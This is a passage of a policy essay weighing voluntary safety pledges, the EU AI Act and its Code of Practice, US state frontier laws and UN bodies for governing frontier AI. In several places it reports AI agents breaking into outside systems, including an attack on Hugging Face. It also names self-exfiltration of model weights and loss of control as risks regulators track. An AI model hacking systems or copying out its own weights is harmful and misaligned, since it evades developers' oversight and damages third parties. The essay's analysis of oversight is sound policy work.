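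The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act came closer to measuring the cost of compliance. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, then calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, replied that the think tank had misread them, because the higher costs applied only to firms that weren't already doing any of the required work. These estimates concern products such as software for sorting job applications, and they predate the Act's duties for general-purpose models, so they are weak evidence of what a frontier developer would pay.

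The best evidence on frontier developers comes from Anthropic, which says it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at "reasonable costs" to the company. Anthropic is judging its own spending, gives no figures, and warns that the same may not be true of stronger safeguards.

Critics of regulation worry more about small firms. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of the CCIA, told a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent state laws could especially burden smaller businesses and lead some services to withdraw from a state. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress could provide consistency by matching the strongest state protections. Schruers's point has some force against laws that cover every business using AI, but less against frontier safety bills. The FRONTIER Act,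 a bill in the US House, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Utah's bill used the same threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year, and few start-ups would come near either limit.

### Company promises and the White House Accord

Many developers already have voluntary rules, set out in company safety frameworks that rely on if-then commitments. A company names a dangerous capability in advance, such as helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and says which safeguards it will have in place if a model acquires it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since drawn on the frameworks for their own rules, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

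In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta and China's Zhipu, promised to set thresholds beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the text contained no penalty for breaking the promise.

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign.

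The one-page document describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they do not hack into systems unintentionally. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

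The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no common auditor and sets no testing method, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text also allows that governments might later turn its terms into law, as Business Standard reports.

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should also have met by then. In December it was therefore too early to judge whether the companies were doing what they had promised.

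But the accord already has the weakness that Guha and colleagues identified in audits. A company hires its own auditor, and no public body supervises the auditor's work. An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it to the board, but nothing in the accord stops the board from releasing the model anyway.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

The clearest test of voluntary rules so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed the most demanding promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, does not contain that unconditional promise.

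Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on every frontier developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

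Anthropic had also found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Uncertain results made this much less likely, and by then the US government was more interested in competitiveness.

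Some of the safeguards in the old policy may also be impossible for any one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that described protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined its future safeguards weakly enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

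Under the new version, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Otherwise it mostly promises openness. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a list of safety goals it calls "not hard commitments".

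Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, and it applies to every voluntary pledge to stop. But a company would most need such a pledge in a close race, and the new policy leaves Anthropic free to continue in one if its rivals are careless. Anthropic also made the change before the pledge had put it at any disadvantage, since it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed and which made no exception for what competitors might do.

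Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing the company to build the ASL-3 classifiers and encouraging rivals to adopt similar frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily paused some work in the summer of 2026 after their agents' break-ins. Voluntary rules seem to work reasonably well when a company can adopt a safeguard without giving up much, or when an incident has just embarrassed it. There is much less reason to rely on them when a company could lose its place at the frontier by keeping a promise.

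Anthropic itself doesn't think voluntary rules are enough. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which frontier developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough.

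## The case for binding law: the EU AI Act

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because a careful company could lose its place at the frontier while its rivals carried on. People who favour binding law accept this reasoning but conclude that a legislature should require every company to do safety work, so that careful companies are not put at a disadvantage by doing it alone.

Suppose two developers are about to release competing models, and each would need two months to test its model properly. If only one runs the tests, the other has the market to itself for two months. Both might prefer that everyone tested, since a disaster would hurt the whole industry, but neither can count on the other, so both skip the tests. Suppose a law then requires the tests, and the likely penalty for skipping them is larger than two months of sales. Testing still takes each company two months, but it no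 longer puts either one behind its competitor.

Law also applies to companies that would never have volunteered, and it gives a public authority some say over risks that a company would otherwise accept on everyone else's behalf. Changing a statute takes a public vote, so a company can't rewrite it at will as it can its own policy.

All this depends on the law covering the main competitors. The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so most leading developers would rather comply than leave. But a developer that stays out of the EU market has no obligations under the Act and can still compete everywhere else.

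### How general-purpose models entered a product law

The European Commission modelled its April 2021 proposal for the Act on the EU's product-safety rules. Under those rules, a manufacturer of toys or lifts checks that its product meets essential requirements, usually by following technical standards, and then puts a CE mark on it. Article 1 of the Act, in the text that ETO reproduces, still reflects this origin, because it lists improving the EU's internal market as a purpose alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

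The Commission sorted AI systems by the danger of their intended use. The Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring and the mass scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. It classes others as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants or serves as a safety component in a medical device. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Lighter transparency duties cover chatbots and deepfakes, and the Act imposes almost no obligations on the rest, such as spam filters.

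A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because it has no single intended use. The same model can write a birthday poem, sort job applications or debug malware, and its developer cannot know what other companies will build on it. The 2021 draft had no rules for such models. National governments in the EU Council added some in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out. The European Parliament proposed tougher ones in June 2023.

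In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding duties on models and proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. France and Germany had promising developers in Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Under the compromise reached that December, every provider of a general-purpose model must meet some documentation requirements, but only providers of the most capable models must test them and reduce their risks. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

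The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems depend on how a system is used, while its rules on general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever people do with it.

### Which models the strictest rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many other products. Under the European Commission's rough test, given in its *General FAQ*, a model's training compute should exceed 10^23 FLOP, and it should be able to generate language, or images or video from text.

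The stricter duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the Act's text, a systemic risk has to meet several conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
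- It can spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

The definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the set of covered models may change over time, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges. A model could therefore leave the category while remaining just as useful to a criminal as when it entered. That is defensible if the purpose is to catch new dangers early, but it makes the category a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

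A model can enter the category in two ways. It enters if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of July 2026). The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users (Future of Life Institute, *Annex XIII*). The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it.

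An outsider can estimate the training compute of an ordinary language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

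Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the threshold. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the result is very different:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is at nearly four times the threshold. The figures are roughly those Meta published for two of its 2024 models, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. The smaller model would have crossed the threshold if it had been trained on about 24 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb covers only pre-training. The Act also counts other computing that improves the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning or generating artificial training data, so a model just below the threshold on this estimate may be above it.

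The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act's preamble assumes developers know this before training ends, because they must reserve the computing power in advance. The provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask it to reconsider after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category, while protecting trade secrets.

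### What the threshold misses

Legislators like training compute as a measure because it is easy to estimate before anyone has tested a model. But, as Guha and colleagues warned, a compute threshold can miss a small but powerful model. The Commission could designate such a model, but only after finding out that it was dangerous.

The threshold also does little to regulate people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that.

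The threshold may also soon catch too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

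The Commission can do much of this without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and it can add benchmarks. The Commission says the threshold is under review. Raising it would spare smaller developers but make it easier to miss efficient models, so a higher threshold would work best alongside a test of what a model can do.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

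A provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must keep technical documentation, including its test results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must tell companies that build on the model enough about its capabilities and limits for them to comply with the law themselves. It must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

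Article 55 adds further duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

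There is no exemption for open weights here.

Article 55 is short, and a company's engineers would not know what to do from reading it. "Adequate" security might mean keeping out an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service. European standards are supposed to supply the detail eventually. Until then, a provider can rely on an approved code of practice or show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

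### The Code's safety chapter

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of these models. A third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio and Anka Reuel, whose work on risk and technical governance appeared earlier, were among the people who led the drafting. They spent nine months on it and took comments from developers and civil society.

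A company that follows the chapter first writes a framework describing how it manages systemic risk. Before it releases a model, it identifies the risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process until they are.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other systemic risks their model poses, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, they must run evaluations, work through scenarios, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The evaluations must include open-ended testing, because a fixed list of questions will not reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

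#### Acceptance criteria

The most important step is deciding which risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers based at least partly on what the model can do, including at least one tier the current model has not reached. It must also say which safeguards it would need at each tier.

A company might set its first biological tier at helping a novice find published information, and its second at helping someone with a science degree carry out a dangerous procedure. Suppose its new model falls just short of the second tier in tests. The Code requires a safety margin because testers may not have found everything the model can do, and users may bypass its safeguards. The company should therefore probably treat the model as having reached the second tier.

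If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. The provision makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic has signed the Code, so its commitments to the EU still include part of the unconditional promise it removed from its own policy in February 2026.

But the company still chooses its own criteria. No official has decided how much added risk of a biological attack Europeans should accept, and two companies could set quite different limits. The Seoul commitments have a similar weakness, but under the Act the company has to justify its choice to a regulator that can question it.

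#### Model reports and outside evaluators

The company puts the justification in a model report, which it normally gives to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It also includes the evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see some of what the model wrote as well as its score. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in the meantime. The company must update the report every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, or sooner if a serious incident or new capability undermines its reasoning.

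Outsiders must also evaluate the model before release, unless the company qualifies for an exemption. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it can do so by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. Showing similar safety requires detailed information about both models, so companies will mostly have to use their own earlier models for comparison. The exemption for a lack of evaluators worries me less than it might in a mature industry, because few people can do the work, but it gives companies little reason to help the field grow.

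After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, or retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules. These requirements are considerably stronger than those in the White House Accord. Companies still pick their evaluators under the Code, but they have to explain their choice of pre-release evaluators, and the AI Office receives the available reports.

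#### Incident reports

When a model may have contributed to a serious incident, the company has to send a first report within a fixed time of learning of the model's involvement.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
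| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Further reports are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report, which must analyse the cause, is due within 60 days of resolution. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like an incident subject to the five-day deadline. However, it began in a test environment, and it is difficult to determine how far the Act covers models before release.

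### Who signed the Code

By early August 2025 companies had divided as follows:

- Whole Code: about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Aleph Alpha.
- Safety and security chapter only: xAI, which objected to other parts of the Code, especially on copyright.
- None of it: Meta, which said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were also absent from the list.

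The European Commission (2025) warned that some signatories might not appear on its list immediately. In 2026, it described most of the relevant providers as signatories in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

Meta's refusal did not exempt it from the Act. A company that does not sign still has every duty in Articles 53 and 55 and must show by other means that it meets them. In this respect binding law does what its supporters want, since the duties do not depend on a voluntary promise. But a non-signatory also gets to propose its own method of showing compliance, and the Commission then has to decide whether it is good enough.

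### The Commission's powers and fines

The duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year the AI Office collected information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. It has said it still prefers to start with these dialogues, but it can now use its formal powers if they fail.

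*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out how much access to a company's AI model the European Commission can demand. This can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the tests and adapt its model to them. When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

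The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls these measures requests, but a company that ignores one can face a fine. If a company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

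The July regulation adds an urgent version of these powers. If there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on preliminary evidence that the company has broken the law. This would be the Commission's fastest tool in an emergency. But Articles 91 to 93 do not mention such orders, so a company that received one might well challenge its legal basis.

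The maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, while a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million, or three-quarters of a year's revenue. Elsewhere the Act gives small firms the lower of its two limits, but Article 101 does not. However, the Commission must keep every fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

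The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, whether deliberately or through negligence, for supplying misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. It must consider the company's commitments under the Code when setting the amount, which gives companies another reason to sign it.

Whether a fine deters a large developer depends on the chance of being caught. If skipping some safety work saved a company €200 million and the fine would be €1.5 billion, the company would save money on average unless its chance of paying was at least 13%. Few companies ever pay the maximum. The power to withdraw a model may deter a large developer more, because losing the European market for a few months could cost far more than any fine. Even a modest fine could bankrupt a start-up.

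### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Companies had complained that the high-risk rules would apply before the standards they needed were ready. The proposal tied the start of those rules to the availability of standards and other support, but the final law postponed them to fixed dates. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

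| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
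| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Omnibus left the part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI largely intact. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or change the 10^25 threshold or the maximum fines. The new bans on intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material give developers a legal reason to use safeguards, such as output filters, that can block much of this material.

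Still, the delay weakens the claim that companies can rely on a law not to change. It also supports Guha and colleagues' warning about legislating before anyone knows how to test for compliance. European legislators set a deadline for high-risk systems, found that the technical standards would not be ready, and postponed it by well over a year. The general-purpose rules avoided a similar delay partly because the Code gave companies something to follow in the meantime.

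### Frontier laws in US states

California and New York regulate frontier developers much more lightly than the EU does. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and reserves its main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers much the same companies but requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois has since passed its own frontier law. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York, whereas the EU could fine a company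 with a €50 billion turnover €1.5 billion. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn, a power that neither California nor New York gives its regulator.

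## The case for international institutions: the United Nations

The EU can make developers test their models because they don't want to lose the European market. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so most developers would lose little business by leaving. At a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, its prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off a company's models in an emergency (allAfrica, 2026). Barbados is unlikely to be able to impose either condition alone.

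People who favour international institutions start from the fact that a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the frontier models, but the harm can occur anywhere. Poorer countries are also the least prepared for it. According to Global Issues, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to incidents such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six.

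The argument for binding law also applies between countries. Governments can keep their safety rules light to attract developers or stay ahead of a rival, and no world legislature exists to stop them. An agreement between states is the nearest substitute. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the practical case in Geneva in July 2026, saying that if countries agree on how to test systems and who is responsible for them, "safety travels with the technology" (UN, 2026).

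Another argument is that people who bear a risk should, in fairness, have some say in it. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a UN advisory body, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

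Reducing the risk and giving everyone a say are separate aims, and they may need different institutions. A limit on training frontier models depends mostly on the few countries where developers train them. Bringing in the other 190 or so would make the limit more legitimate but slower to negotiate. Wide membership matters more for sharing incident reports, or for testing models in languages their developers don't speak.

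### Three models for a world body

Proposals for a world AI body usually borrow from one of three organisations, which do very different jobs.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, gives governments a shared assessment of climate science but cannot make anyone cut emissions. Hundreds of researchers review the published work on climate change and write an assessment every five to seven years. Government delegates then approve its summary line by line. This is slow and sometimes weakens the wording, but it makes the findings hard for governments to disown later. The first assessment, in 1990, helped prepare the UN climate treaty of 1992.

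The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for matters such as pilot licences and the airworthiness of aircraft. Its council of 36 states adopts them by a two-thirds majority. A country that does not follow a standard must notify the organisation. ICAO cannot ground an aeroplane, but its founding treaty requires countries to recognise each other's certificates only if these meet the minimum standards. A country that ignores the standards therefore risks having other countries turn its airlines away.

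Countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. If the figures don't match and the country cannot explain why, the agency's board can refer the case to the Security Council. The system depends on counting physical material, and it can miss what a country hides. Iraq, for example, ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

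An AI body modelled on the IPCC would need only experts and a budget. One modelled on ICAO would also need tests good enough to serve as standards, and for many risks those tests do not yet exist. An inspectorate would need governments to let foreigners examine some of their most valuable technology. So far the UN has built something like the IPCC.

### What the UN has built since 2023

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can discuss almost anything and recommend what states should do. It can make binding decisions about the UN itself, such as setting its budget or creating a new panel, but it cannot order a government to pass a law or a company to test a model.

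| Date | Step | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Recommendation |
| July 2024 | China-led resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries | Recommendation |
| September 2024 | Advisory body's final report | Expert advice |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Political commitment |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | Creates the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue |
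| February 2026 | Vote on the Panel's members | Appoints 40 experts for three years |
| July 2026 | Panel's preliminary report and first Global Dialogue | None, but both inform governments |

The Assembly adopted both 2024 resolutions without a vote. China's resolution had the support of 140 countries, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). Neither covered military AI.

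Guterres had set up the advisory body in 2023. Its recommendations included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a global framework for data and a small AI office inside the UN. According to a UN press release, Guterres told states that he fully supported the recommendations. The advisers also considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. They decided not to recommend one yet, but thought that states might need one if the risks became more serious.

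Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact at a summit that same month, taking up the ideas for a panel and a dialogue. Guterres called the compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance" in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*. The compact is a political agreement that no parliament had to ratify, and it does not legally bind states.

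Resolution 79/325 then created the two bodies, again by consensus. Iraq spoke after the adoption for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. According to the UN's press summary, it said the group had been flexible but still wanted serious help with building capacity and a real part in AI governance. In the same summary, Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to companies and civil society as well as governments.

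### The Panel and the Dialogue at work

In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine, which objected to a Russian member, abstained. AP (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Some 70 countries cast no vote, so the result is stronger evidence of US isolation than of enthusiasm among other countries.

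Guterres said he chose the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by the UN's telecommunications, technology and cultural bodies. Two members are American and two are Chinese. Bengio chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner.

The Panel works much faster than the IPCC. It needs to, because a two-year-old assessment of AI describes obsolete models. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment, and its first full report is due in 2027. Like the IPCC, it mainly assesses existing research. But its members serve in a personal capacity, independently of governments and companies, and governments do not approve its text line by line. As a result, no government has committed itself to the findings, and a minister who dislikes them can more easily dismiss them.

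The preliminary report covers seven areas, from the economy and the environment to child safety and the reliability of AI systems, and warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. According to the accompanying release from UN (2026), it may be too late to act on a risk by the time the evidence is clear. The Panel therefore publishes shorter briefs between its reports. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Panel published one in September that described how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face about two months earlier.

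The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. By comparison, 28 countries signed the Bletchley declaration. The Dialogue gives governments, companies and researchers a place to compare policies, and its co-chairs summarise what they heard. It does not make rules. A second meeting is due in 2027.

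This is modest, but useful to a government with no AI specialists. A health ministry deciding whether to buy a diagnostic chatbot can now read an assessment by people who don't work for the seller. The Panel's brief of November 2026, for example, recommended that countries test models in their own languages, because models perform far worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles and can be less safe in them.

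### A binding treaty outside the UN

The nearest thing to a binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can also join the convention. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025.

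By signing the convention, a government mostly signals an intention. It is bound once it has ratified the convention and the convention has entered into force. Entry into force comes about three months after five parties have ratified, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The convention had not entered into force by late 2025, though later ratifications could have changed that.

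Countries that ratify the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. They must assess risks, give people some way to challenge harmful uses and consider whether to ban certain systems. These duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each country can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to work that protects national security.

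The convention has no compute threshold, no compulsory evaluations for frontier models and no inspectors. A meeting of the parties reviews how well they comply. The convention could help someone wrongly denied a benefit by a government algorithm, but it would do little about a model that escapes its developer's control. It also shows how much states give up to get a binding text. 46 European governments, the United States and several others could agree on this one partly because it left each of them to decide what to require of private developers.

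### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a short statement asking for more than the UN had so far attempted. President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including compulsory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
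2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The third request would combine some of ICAO's work with some of the IAEA's. But the signatories agreed only to "explore" it, and the text does not specify any thresholds or what states would do once a model crossed one.

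The original list has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. It includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. Reports differ on whether France and Britain signed. Neither is on the original list, but the statement stayed open and either could have joined later. Global Issues reported a total of 32 states and the Commission by 20 November.

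French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a summit that issued the Paris Call for AI Security. According to Macron, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it by 23 November. He wants to make acceptance of its principles a condition for market access, which is roughly how aviation standards are enforced. This would help countries like Barbados, because a developer that can ignore one small market cannot easily ignore 18 countries acting together. It would also turn a voluntary statement into something close to a trade barrier, which countries whose developers faced it would probably contest.

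Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created after the 2008 financial crisis. Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to agree on standards, and its members review one another's compliance, but it has no legal power to enforce them. A similar board for AI could start work without a treaty, but it would leave out most of the world, so it would address the argument from risk better than the argument from fairness.

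Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 may provide a venue for something similar. In the FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain would make AI central to its presidency and work towards a single set of global principles and standards.

### What the Security Council could do

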